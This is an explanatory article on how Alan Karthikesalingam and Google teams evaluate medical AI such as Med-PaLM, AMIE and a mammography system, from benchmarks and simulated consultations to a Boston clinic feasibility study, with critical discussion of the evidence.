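# Alan Karthikesalingam on testing medical AI before it is used in care

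## What does Alan Karthikesalingam say medical AI must show before it is used?

Alan Karthikesalingam is a Principal Scientist and Director at Google DeepMind, working on AI for medicine and biology. He studied neuroscience and medicine at Cambridge, trained as a surgeon in London, took a PhD in vascular surgery and is an honorary lecturer at Imperial College London. According to his Google Research staff profile, *Alan Karthikesalingam*, he founded and led the work on Med-PaLM, a family of language models that answer medical questions, and on AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that conducts medical consultations. He now leads AI co-clinician, a programme on AI that works with patients and doctors under a physician's authority, and AI co-scientist, which helps researchers form hypotheses. He shares the leadership of some of these projects with others, including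 the Google researcher Vivek Natarajan, who was Med-PaLM's lead researcher and co-leads AMIE, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Vivek Natarajan*. Before language models, Karthikesalingam's teams built narrower tools, and an earlier biography on the RTS website lists studies of breast cancer screening, blinding eye diseases and early warning of acute kidney injury.

Karthikesalingam has stated his position on testing publicly since 2019, mostly in papers with several authors, many of them Google employees. Unless otherwise noted, he expressed the views below jointly with others.

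### Five kinds of evidence

Studies of medical AI differ greatly in how much they can establish about patient care. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, establish the least. For example, Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Benchmarks cost little to run and let researchers compare models on equal terms. But an exam question already contains the relevant facts, so a good score is weak evidence that the model would have drawn those facts out of a worried patient.

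A retrospective study runs the AI on existing records. The patients and their diseases are real, the study can include a very large number of cases, and researchers often know how each one turned out. But the AI had no part in anyone's care, and the records contain only what clinicians chose to examine and note at the time.

In a simulation with patient actors, people trained to play a patient from a written case talk to the AI or to a doctor, and graders score both. These simulations are usually modeled on the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to test their students. The AI must ask the questions itself, and graders can score a consultation without knowing whether the AI or a doctor conducted it. The actors have no illness that can get worse, so there is no health outcome to measure. Simulations test a conversational system better than old records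 do, but for a system that reads scans, a large archive of real scans is more informative than actors.

A prospective feasibility study sets its plan in advance, then follows real patients as they receive care. AMIE's first clinic study was a prospective feasibility study in which 98 patients completed both the AI conversation and their appointment. If every patient gets the new tool, such a study can show that the tool works in a clinic and that people will use it, but not that it improves on usual care. It is also poor at detecting rare harm. If a study of 100 patients records no serious injuries, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100.

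A randomized controlled trial assigns participants by chance to the new tool or to a comparison, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tool. The strength of the evidence still depends on who took part and what the trial measured. A cardiology trial of AMIE randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the AI, but they worked on past cases, so the trial measured the quality of their written assessments, not patients' health.

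### The 2019 article

Karthikesalingam's fullest early statement on this question is an opinion article in *BMC Medicine*, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019). It examines why so few AI systems had reached clinics despite a large amount of promising research. All five authors worked for Google, which funded the article, and Christopher Kelly wrote the first draft.

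Kelly and colleagues' first complaint was that the vast majority of studies were retrospective. They expected systems to perform worse on real-world data that differed from their training data, and argued that only prospective studies would reveal how useful a system is. They wanted peer-reviewed randomized trials to be the gold standard, preferably with clinical outcomes as the endpoint. Few such trials existed in 2019, and some had disappointing results. A system for detecting childhood cataracts did well in a small prospective study but was less accurate than senior clinicians in a randomized trial. Another trial tested software that interprets recordings of a baby's heart rate during labour, and found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies. Kelly and colleagues called this a cautionary example, because a more accurate reading does not necessarily lead to better care.

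The article also criticizes numbers that AI researchers often report, such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Many clinicians find it hard to interpret, and it does not describe how the model performs once someone sets a threshold for action. Readers need other measures to judge that performance, namely sensitivity (the share of sick people the model flags), specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) and positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are sick).

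A later Google study shows how much these can differ. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on the past scans of 115,973 British women. Specificity was high, at 94.3%, but because cancer is rare among screened women, about six in seven flags were false alarms. The system flagged about 65 of every 1,000 women, and roughly nine of those 65 had cancer or developed it within 39 months.

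Even a full set of such figures does not show whether using the model improves patients' care, which the 2019 article considers most important to patients. The article therefore recommends measuring quality of care, variation between professionals, efficiency and, above all, patient outcomes. It also recommends decision curve analysis, which credits a model for the cases it catches and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The penalty is weighted by how many unnecessary interventions a clinician would accept to catch one more case.

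Each developer tends to report results on its own population, which makes it difficult for a hospital to choose between products. Kelly and colleagues proposed that healthcare providers assemble independent test sets from their own patients. These would be representative samples, with no extra cases of disease added to make the statistics easier, and developers could not use them for training. Developers could adjust their systems on a separate local dataset before the test. They also called for external validation, meaning tests on data from institutions that supplied none of the training data. A review cited in the article found that only 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical imaging had done this.

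### The dangers it names

*Dataset shift* is a change in the data after training, as patients, equipment and clinical habits change. A new algorithm can itself cause the shift by altering how clinicians work. In a 2026 study, Kelly and colleagues encountered this problem when they ran Google's mammography system silently alongside normal screening in London in 2023 and 2024. They had set the threshold for flagging a scan using data from around 2016. Within about two weeks, the AI was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team raised the threshold, but at the second service the AI still recalled 10% of women. This was more than five percentage points above the human readers, while the study's target was a gap of no more than two.

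*Confounders* are features that happen to accompany a disease in the training data. One skin cancer model was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. A pneumonia model learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines. A model that relies on confounders may score well at the hospital that supplied its data but fail at one with different practices.

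*Poor generalisation* can occur even without an obvious false clue, because hospitals differ in their equipment, laboratory methods and coding of diagnoses. In one study of abnormal chest X-rays, the same model at the same threshold had a specificity of 1.000 on one dataset and 0.566 on another. It cleared every healthy person in the first dataset but wrongly flagged more than four in ten in the second.

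*Bias* means that a model's failures fall on particular groups. Some models matched dermatologists at telling benign from malignant moles but did worse on darker skin, because they were trained on open datasets made up mostly of images of fair-skinned patients. This gap is especially serious because patients with darker skin already present with more advanced skin disease and have lower survival rates. According to the article, developers should break down performance by age, ethnicity, sex, location and social position before deployment.

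An accurate system can also do harm. Kelly and colleagues warned that if an AI finds more of the mildest breast abnormalities, more women may undergo treatment with little benefit. After US regulators approved an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammography in the late 1990s, radiologists who used it recalled significantly more women, but outcomes did not improve.

For these reasons the authors wanted testing to continue after approval, with monitoring of released systems to catch a decline in performance. They also wanted regulation to balance the pace of innovation against potential harm. For systems that keep learning, they preferred periodic updates, each made after a full evaluation, to continuous changes that might let the system drift.

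The article sets strict requirements for the kind of evidence but is rather vague about how much is needed. It gives no minimum accuracy or number of patients. It also says randomized trials "may not always be appropriate or feasible", without specifying which tools could go without one. That exception is reasonable for, say, a minor software update, but it leaves developers a good deal of room to decide when they have tested enough.

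### The breast screening paper and the dispute over openness

A few months later, Karthikesalingam was one of 31 authors on a *Nature* paper that applied some of these principles. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues compared an early version of the mammography system with the decisions that radiologists had made in practice, on scans from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US. They used follow-up of 39 months in the UK and 27 in the US to determine which women had cancer. The long follow-up matters because radiologists decide who gets a biopsy, so cancers they missed would not show up in a short one.

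The system's specificity was 5.7 percentage points higher than that of US radiologists, and its sensitivity was 9.4 points higher. In Britain, where two readers examine each scan, its specificity was 1.2 points higher than the first reader's. Its sensitivity was 2.7 points higher, but the uncertainty ranged from 3 points lower to 8.5 points higher, which supports only the claim that the AI was not meaningfully worse. It did not beat the British readers' joint decision, which is the standard of care there. In a test of generalisation, a version trained only on British scans still outperformed the US radiologists, but by a smaller margin. The comparison was retrospective, most of the images came from one manufacturer's machines, and McKinney and colleagues wrote that prospective studies would have to establish the benefit to patients.

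The main objection was that outsiders could not check the work. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) made it in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature*. Google had not released the code, saying that it depended too heavily on internal tools. For two of the system's three neural networks, Google's paper omitted the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step of training. It also left out the settings for the random alterations applied to training images, which can affect performance considerably. The critics pointed to standard ways of packaging code and models for others to run. If patient data had to stay private, they wrote, Google could at least release the model's predictions and the correct labels, so that others could redo the statistics. Without such materials, they wrote, the paper became "a promotion of a closed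 technology". In a statement from his institution, UHN (*Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*), Benjamin Haibe-Kains called the field's weak norms for sharing "detrimental to our progress".

Karthikesalingam and six colleagues replied to Haibe-Kains and colleagues in the same issue. They accepted that some training settings were missing and supplied them in an addendum. They noted that any researcher could apply for access to the British database, which Google had helped to fund, and that another group had already published results from it. The American scans belonged to a hospital system and were not theirs to share. They declined to release the remaining code, saying that most of it was written for Google's own computing systems and was "of scant scientific value". They also declined to release the trained model, arguing that regulators would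 probably treat it as a medical device and that people might misuse it without oversight. They added that liability was unsettled, that a model can leak information about the patients in its training data, and that medical technology has to remain a sustainable business.

The reply answers the complaint about missing settings and a fair part of the one about British data. It does not answer the central point, because a competent team could now build a similar system but still could not confirm that Google's own system produced the published figures. Nor does the reply take up the suggestion to release predictions and labels. The risk of misuse is a good argument against putting a medical device on the open internet, but a much weaker one against letting a few vetted outsiders test the model under supervision, which the reply does not discuss. The appeal to a sustainable business is honest,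 but the critics had no reason to accept it as grounds for secrecy.

The reply ended with a promise of extensive testing before clinical use. Kelly and colleagues did part of this testing in a 2026 study, of which Karthikesalingam is not an author. The updated system found 54.1% of cancers on past scans from five British screening services, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower. The silent run in London then covered 9,266 women. The AI's output did not influence their care, so six years after the *Nature* paper, the researchers still could not report an effect on patients.

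### From answering questions to holding conversations

By then Karthikesalingam's own work had moved to language models. In May 2023, when he was a research lead at Google Health, he and Natarajan appeared on the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast episode *Google’s Exploration of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2023) to describe how their team was adapting these models to clinical uses and evaluating them. Two years later, he and his colleague Anil Palepu discussed AMIE, a system meant to talk directly to patients, in another episode, *Google’s Efforts to Build Patient-Facing AI* (2025).

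In the second interview, Karthikesalingam and Palepu explained that AMIE learned from invented consultations, in which language models played the doctor, the patient, a critic and a moderator. With structured feedback and access to search, these worked better than transcripts of real consultations, which were too noisy. The two also discussed the "long tail" of medicine, the many rare diseases and unusual presentations. Even a large collection of real conversations will contain few examples of any one of them, but a simulator can produce as many as its designers want.

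Invented patients ease one of the problems in the 2019 article by filling gaps in the record, but they bring back another because they behave as a language model predicts patients will. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and leave out what embarrasses them. If the simulator doesn't reproduce this accurately, the data AMIE receives will shift with its first real patient. An actor working from a script would not necessarily expose the problem.

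## What do his teams measure instead of exam scores?

Karthikesalingam's teams began with exam scores, but their first results showed that a model could do well on an exam and still give many poor answers to everyday medical questions. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), of which he is a senior author, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues reported that Flan-PaLM, a Google language model, answered 67.6% of the MedQA exam questions correctly, more than 17 percentage points above the previous record. The team then gave the model the kind of questions people type into a search engine, without multiple-choice options, and asked clinicians to grade its answers. The clinicians judged that only 62% of the answers agreed with scientific consensus and that about 30% could lead to harm.

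A multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model can decide what to include in an answer and what to leave out, so his team built a grading scheme for long answers. Clinicians checked each answer for wrong content, important omissions, bias against particular groups, and the likelihood and severity of harm. Lay people judged whether it addressed what the person wanted to know and whether it was helpful. Med-PaLM, a model the team had tuned with a small number of example answers, agreed with consensus in 93% of cases, as did clinicians who answered the same questions. But about 19% of its answers contained incorrect or inappropriate material, compared with about 1% of the clinicians' answers, and lay readers found them helpful less often.

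Med-PaLM 2 raised the MedQA score to 86.5%. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (2025), Singhal, Tu and colleagues also had physicians compare its answers with other physicians' answers. The graders preferred the model's answers on eight of nine axes. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant information, the same weakness as before. In a pilot with questions from real care, specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to generalists' answers 65% of the time, but they preferred other specialists' answers overall.

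In all of this work, someone else had already written the question, so none of it tested whether a model could get the facts by interviewing a patient.

### Consultations by text chat

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested whether AMIE could do that. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan are the last two authors. The study used 159 cases written by clinical providers in Canada, the UK and India. For each case, a patient actor held separate typed consultations with AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians (PCPs), in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the doctor each then filled in a questionnaire with a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and a plan for what to do next. The actor graded each conversation on 26 axes. Three specialists in the relevant field,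 who also did not know the source, graded the conversations and questionnaires on 32 axes.

AMIE did better than the doctors on 25 of the actors' axes and 30 of the specialists'. The actors saw no difference in how well AMIE and the doctors acknowledged mistakes, which came up in only 46 cases. The specialists saw no difference in whether the consultations were free of made-up information, or in how well AMIE and the doctors judged whether a case needed more than a text chat. AMIE's first entry was also the correct diagnosis more often than the doctors' was, and its first ten entries included the correct diagnosis more often. The top-ten comparison favours AMIE, because it listed ten conditions and the doctors listed about five on average.

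To find out where this advantage came from, the team then gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked it for a diagnosis. It did about as well with these as with its own conversations, and better than the doctors who had asked the questions. AMIE was therefore roughly equal to the doctors at drawing out information and better at interpreting it. The consultation study showed that AMIE could take a competent history, but its lead over the doctors came from interpreting information, a skill that exams already tested by supplying the facts.

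There are good reasons to doubt that AMIE would keep its lead in a clinic. Doctors rarely assess a new complaint by typing to the patient in real time. They use text for things like repeat prescriptions and test results, and are more used to taking a history by telephone or video. The doctors in the study had two practice sessions, whereas Google had optimized AMIE for this kind of conversation. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the study "should not be regarded as representative of usual practice in (tele)medicine". They also note that AMIE's replies were much longer and more structured, which may have made it seem to have spent more time on them. Most of the axes were about empathy and communication, so AMIE could have won many of them if length alone made it seem more caring.

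Another problem is that actors are neither ill nor frightened. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* that patients in AMIE's Boston clinic study rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had. Simulations can also leave out the patients a system serves poorly. When Tu and colleagues tested AMIE on AI-simulated patients with different personalities and backgrounds, its diagnoses were worse for those with poor English literacy.

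Only ten of the 159 cases were designed around patients with no new worrying diagnosis, although most primary care work is ruling disease out. If AMIE suspected disease too readily, its scores on these cases would barely drop, but in a clinic it would send healthy people for tests. It did slightly better than the doctors on those ten cases, but ten are too few to show whether it has this problem.

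### Managing a disease over three visits

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extended the test from diagnosis to treatment. It compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India on 100 cases, handled by text chat over three visits. Between visits, new test results came in and the patient's condition changed. This version of AMIE had one component that talked to the patient and a slower one that looked up clinical guidelines and drew up a plan. The main finding was that AMIE's management was non-inferior to the doctors', meaning not meaningfully worse.

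The *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper contains the referees' reports, the authors' replies and the results for each visit. At the first visit, specialists considered 95% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the doctors'. They found its treatment recommendations precise enough in 96% of cases, compared with 62% for the doctors. At the same visit, 96% of AMIE's plans and 90% of the doctors' were free of significant error, a difference that could be due to chance. AMIE was clearly ahead on this measure only at the third visit. AMIE and the doctors were equally good at avoiding inappropriate tests at every visit. So AMIE's plans were more complete and more specific, but there is little evidence that they were safer.

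The referees did not accept the first version of the paper. One asked how the team had calculated its statistics, because a difference of 100% versus 98% had come out as highly significant. The team found a software error that affected five of its 45 tests, and two of those five results were no longer significant after the error was fixed. The team also replaced single ratings with ratings by three specialists per case. The same referee questioned whether it was fair to grade doctors from Canada and India against British guidelines. The team replied that the doctors could consult the guidelines throughout, but added to the paper that the doctors might have been less familiar with them.

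Another question was whether AMIE was needed at all. At the referee's request, the team repeated the study with AI-simulated patients and automated grading. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general model, held better consultations without any of AMIE's medical additions than the version of AMIE in the study. Adding AMIE's planning components to the newer model made little or no difference. On RxQA, a new benchmark of questions about medicines, OpenAI's GPT-5 and an updated AMIE both scored 76.3% when they could use drug labels, though AMIE had to find the right labels itself. The team toned down its claims about the design and argued that the paper's lasting contribution was its method of evaluation. That is reasonable, since the three-visit test can be used on any model. But the paper is weak evidence for AMIE in particular, and Google still announced the result as the work of "our best-in-class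 research AI system".

The hardest objections came from an anonymous referee who wanted to see the cases and conversations. The team first released two complete examples, and the referee thought the doctor in one of them had jumped to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis without asking enough questions. Other physicians agreed when the referee showed them the example. The team answered that doctors vary, and that it had picked the examples to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides. It eventually agreed to publish all 120 cases, including 20 used for development, with everything AMIE wrote. This is much more open than Google had been about its breast screening system in 2020. But the team said that releasing the doctors' conversations would require new contracts with more than 20 clinicians, so outsiders can check only AMIE's half of the comparison. If the doctors' consultations were unusually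 poor, matching them would mean less.

The same referee had noticed an error in AMIE's written reasoning, which for a patient with depression included a plan to explain the warning signs of heart attack and stroke. These were irrelevant to the case. The final plan left them out, but the referee argued that such errors would sometimes lead to a wrong answer, and asked how often they occurred. The team replied that to find out, experts would have to read more than 1,200 long records, which was beyond the scope of the study. This reply is not very convincing, because a random sample of 100 would have given a rough estimate. The team did add the problem to the paper's limitations and stated that the system was not ready for real-world use. The referee welcomed the release of the cases and raised no further objections, but the error rate remains unknown.

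### Two video studies with opposite results

Testing by video removes the complaint that doctors had to work in an unfamiliar medium. It is also harder for an AI, which has to notice how a patient looks and sounds and talk them through an examination. Google researchers published two such studies in 2026. In May, Shah and colleagues found that doctors were better than the AI. In August, Nagda, Lee and colleagues reported in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* that the AI was as good as doctors or better. Karthikesalingam co-led the May study. He is not an author of the August one, but is thanked in it for support and feedback.

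The May study tested AI co-clinician, in which one component talks to the patient while another tracks the diagnosis and directs the first one's questions. Ten resident doctors played the patients in 20 cases and graded each consultation immediately afterwards. They rated general qualities, such as how empathetic the doctor was and how sensible the diagnosis was, and scored the consultation against a checklist for the particular case. For back pain, the checklist included whether the doctor had checked for fever and injected drug use, which can point to a serious infection.

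On the general scale, AI co-clinician came fairly close to the doctors in diagnosis and management. It compared less well on the checklists, scoring 67% for detecting warning signs, against the doctors' 87%, and 51% for physical examination, against 73%. It matched them in triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The checklists covered seven areas in each of 20 cases, for a total of 140 comparisons. The AI matched or exceeded the doctors in 68 of them, but 49 of those were ties, and the doctors did better in the other 72.

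AI co-clinician did some examinations impressively well. It noticed that a patient was using an inhaler incorrectly and corrected the technique, and it guided another through a shoulder test that pointed to a rotator cuff injury. But it also told a patient to follow its finger, although it has no body, and it did not screen properly for self-harm in a case of depression. Sometimes it reported findings from an examination that had never taken place. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion", meaning that the model fills in findings that would be typical of such a case. This kind of error can be hard to notice in a fluent consultation, and ratings on a general scale may not reflect it. The general scale was also less reliable than the checklists. When two residents played the same case, they ranked the doctors and AI systems similarly on the checklists, but showed no agreement on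 who had addressed the patient's concerns.

This casts some doubt on the earlier text studies, which relied on general scales. Shah and colleagues argue that scales designed for medical students may not expose dangerous failures in an AI.

The August study also used checklists, on which AMIE (Video) scored 83% overall and the doctors scored 68%. Its first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the doctors. Of the 30 PCPs mentioned in the paper's abstract, only ten held consultations; the other 20 graded. Actors thought AMIE was better at assessing and explaining their condition. They favoured the doctors for building rapport, but that difference was not statistically significant.

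| | AI co-clinician (May) | AMIE (Video) (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Two | Three |
| Average time to reply, in automated tests | 21.4 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Doctors who held consultations | 3 | 10 |
| Cases | 20, chosen because sights or sounds were critical | 100, with no skin conditions |
| Patients | 10 resident doctors | 15 professional actors |
| Who filled in the checklists | The same residents | 20 other doctors |
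| Examination score, AI and doctors | 51% and 73% | 74% and 47% |

Part of the change is probably real progress. AMIE (Video) has a third component that only watches, listens and keeps a list of what it notices. In automated tests on short clips, adding it to the component that talks to the patient raised the score from 42% to 58%. The components also work in parallel, so the patient waits much less for a reply.

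But a better AI cannot explain why the doctors' examination score was 26 points lower in August than in May. Their overall checklist score was also lower, at 68% compared with 85%, so AMIE's 83% in August was close to the doctors' score in May. The checklists and cases differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the reversal came from who the doctors were or what the graders asked of them. The May doctors were attending physicians at two academic hospitals, and the authors warn that they may not be typical. In August, according to Nagda and colleagues, the doctors often relied on talking and did not ask patients to perform examination manoeuvres, perhaps out of habit from in-person care. AMIE asked for them systematically, which raises a checklist score, but Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many of these manoeuvres are worth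 the patient's time.

The August cases may also have been easier to solve by conversation alone. A text-only version of AMIE diagnosed them about as accurately as the video version did, whereas the May team had picked cases in which the AI needed to see or hear something.

The grading also changed. The May residents knew when they were talking to a human doctor, which may have raised or lowered their scores. The August study improved on this by using separate graders, though anyone listening to a recording could still tell AMIE's synthetic voice from a person's. In both studies the patients could not see the doctor's face, which made the comparison with a faceless AI more even but took away something doctors normally use to gain a patient's trust.

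Running both systems on the same cases, with the same doctors and graders, would answer most of these questions. Nagda and colleagues reused the 20 cases from May, but only in automated audio simulations, where captions described what the camera would have shown. Even a full comparison could test only signs that an actor can imitate. Most actors cannot produce nystagmus on request, an involuntary eye movement that can indicate a neurological disorder, and AMIE scored 3% on it in the automated tests on video clips.

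## What have studies with real patients and real records shown?

*Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024) announced the first study of AMIE with real patients. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, AMIE would interview patients with new, non-emergency complaints before their appointments, while a doctor watched and could step in at any time. The study aimed to find out whether AMIE could gather useful information and how patients and clinicians felt about it, not whether it improved patients' health.

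The same post reported that on 50 invented breast cancer cases, AMIE's treatment plans were better than those of trainees and oncology fellows but worse than those of attending oncologists. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan also acknowledged that managing real patients is more complex than their written test cases.

### The Boston clinic study

The study ran from April to November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. It appeared as a preprint in March, and *The Lancet* published the final version in October. Karthikesalingam is one of the preprint's five joint leaders.

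Each patient had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that the patient did not need emergency care. Up to five days before the appointment, patients chatted with AMIE by text on a laptop or desktop computer. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, summarized their answers so that they could correct mistakes, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers kept for later comparison and did not show to the patient or the doctor.

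A physician watched every chat through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The physician was to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others, if AMIE caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made.

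Of the 114 patients who enrolled, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. Technical failures and departures from the study protocol accounted for 12 of the other 16, and two patients finished the chat but missed the appointment. The last two turned out to want to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for, one a concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, both of which the study excluded. An actor playing a patient changes the subject like this only if the script requires it, but a system working without supervision would have to recognize when a real patient does so.

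### Zero safety stops

The supervising physicians did not stop any of the 98 conversations, though a conversation can contain mistakes that aren't serious enough to stop it. According to the *Lancet* abstract on Karthikesalingam's Google Research profile, the supervisors noted one hallucination, meaning something AMIE made up, and added clinical information in five interactions. The March preprint had mentioned only three remarks by supervisors. One corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future, one checked symptoms to rule out an emergency, and one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.

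Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes another problem that the count of stops did not include. AMIE listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, which made the patient anxious, and a doctor later rated the conversation "somewhat harmful". Cancer may well have belonged on the list, but a patient who learned this from a chatbot, with no doctor to talk to straight afterwards, could have worried about it for five days.

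Even as a count of serious problems, zero in 98 leaves the true rate quite uncertain. If 3% of AMIE's conversations really needed stopping, the chance of 98 in a row passing without a stop would be 0.97 to the 98th power, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the study therefore rules out rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the eight-month study. If AMIE had talked to all of those patients, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stopped conversations.

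Halfway through the study, after 50 conversations, Brodeur and colleagues also replaced AMIE's language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance. But if the two models are not equally safe, they have to be assessed separately, each on only about 50 conversations without a stop. The same calculation then gives an upper limit of about 6% for each model.

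These limits apply only to patients like those who took part. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older. Participants needed a computer, because the supervision did not work on a phone, and their primary language had to be English. The clinic had screened out emergencies, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognizes them, and missing an emergency could do the most harm. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe.

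### Diagnoses and treatment plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, among the first three in 75% and among the first seven in 90%.

These are good figures for a system that could not examine patients or see their records, but the method somewhat favored AMIE. A suggestion counted as correct even if it was "very close, but not exact". Two of the three physicians who set the final diagnoses also judged whether AMIE's list matched them. One of those two, Adam Rodman, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study.

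In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. It often rested on the judgment of the doctor who saw the patient, and that doctor may have read AMIE's list beforehand. If the list influenced the doctor, the agreement between them would overstate AMIE's accuracy. AMIE was slightly more accurate in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant, and complaints that need no test may be easier to diagnose.

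The team examined AMIE's reasoning and found that its confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not it had the right answer. A doctor therefore could not have relied on that confidence to tell good lists from bad ones.

Eight physicians also graded AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the PCPs, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the PCPs' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues attributed this to the PCPs being able to examine patients and read their records, while AMIE had less information and so left more possibilities open.

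That explanation is plausible, but the Boston ratings are a sign that AMIE might order too many tests for healthy people, a question its first study with actors did not settle.

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) described AMIE and the PCPs as "on par" for overall quality. This is a little too strong, because failing to find a difference in 98 cases does not establish that there is none. The PCPs had also received AMIE's transcript, so in many cases the graders were comparing AMIE with a doctor it had already helped. The blinding was imperfect too. The graders guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. All eight graders were also co-authors of the paper.

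### Did AMIE help doctors and their relationships with patients?

PCPs found AMIE helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 cases, or 75%. The study covered 98 visits, but those 44 are only the ones in which the PCP returned a survey and had read the transcript. In 38 visits the PCP returned no survey, and in another 16 the PCP had not had a chance to read what AMIE sent. PCPs therefore reported that AMIE was helpful in 33 of 98 visits, about a third. Even if all 38 missing surveys had been favourable, the share would have been 72%, below the 75% in the abstract.

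Staff had to email each transcript, and a direct link to the hospital's records could make that faster. Some PCPs found the transcripts inefficient because they arrived outside the time set aside for preparation, so the PCPs had to review the same patient more than once. In 25 of the 44 cases, PCPs thought AMIE might have changed what they did, but the survey could not show whether any change was for the better.

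Google announced the *Lancet* paper with a bolder claim in a post by Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Karthikesalingam did not sign the post. The interviews partly support the headline, since PCPs described patients who arrived with their thoughts in order, which made it easier to build rapport and left more time for advice. But the team interviewed only the ten PCPs who had seen the most study patients, and it had no comparison group of similar patients who had not used AMIE.

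The surveys don't make up for this either. Patients' attitudes improved after the chat, but the scale measured attitudes to AI, not to their doctors. Patients filled it in after the supervising physician had talked to them, which may have contributed to the improvement. Even then, fewer than half thought that AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or that it would keep their information confidential. The doctor at the appointment was not always the patient's regular one, and a single urgent visit shows little about a relationship that may last for years. Brodeur and colleagues left the question of how AI could strengthen that relationship to future research, which reflects the evidence more fairly than the headline does.

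Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam had been more careful in March. They wrote that the study could not support numerical claims about how well AMIE works compared with usual practice, because it had no controlled comparison. They also named the single site and the text-only chat as limitations, and said that larger, controlled studies would follow.

Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs (family doctors), told Hits Radio that the findings were interesting but came from a small study in one American practice. She said the study cannot show how safe or effective AMIE would be without a doctor's oversight, because a doctor supervised every chat and spoke to the patient afterwards. She called for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care and measure patients' outcomes.

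Her most important point is about supervision. The study tested AMIE together with a physician who gave the chat their full attention. Few clinics could spare a physician for this, since that physician could have taken the history instead. The researchers largely agree with her. The *Lancet* paper concludes that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

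Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) pointed out that the study had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The funding does not make the results wrong. The team registered its main outcomes in advance, and the supervisors were hospital physicians, not Google employees. But some supervisors also graded AMIE's work, though never on a case they had supervised. The team has not released its code or prompts, so an independent group would need Google's cooperation to repeat the study.

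### Cardiologists working on past cases

Karthikesalingam's teams have also used real heart patients' records to test AMIE as an assistant to doctors. In a study that Karthikesalingam and Natarajan described in 2024, three general cardiologists assessed 204 patients with suspected inherited heart disease from the text of their test reports. After a two-month break, they saw AMIE's assessments alongside their own and could revise their answers. This improved them in 63.7% of cases and made them worse in 3.4%. But the assisted answer always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the case a second time.

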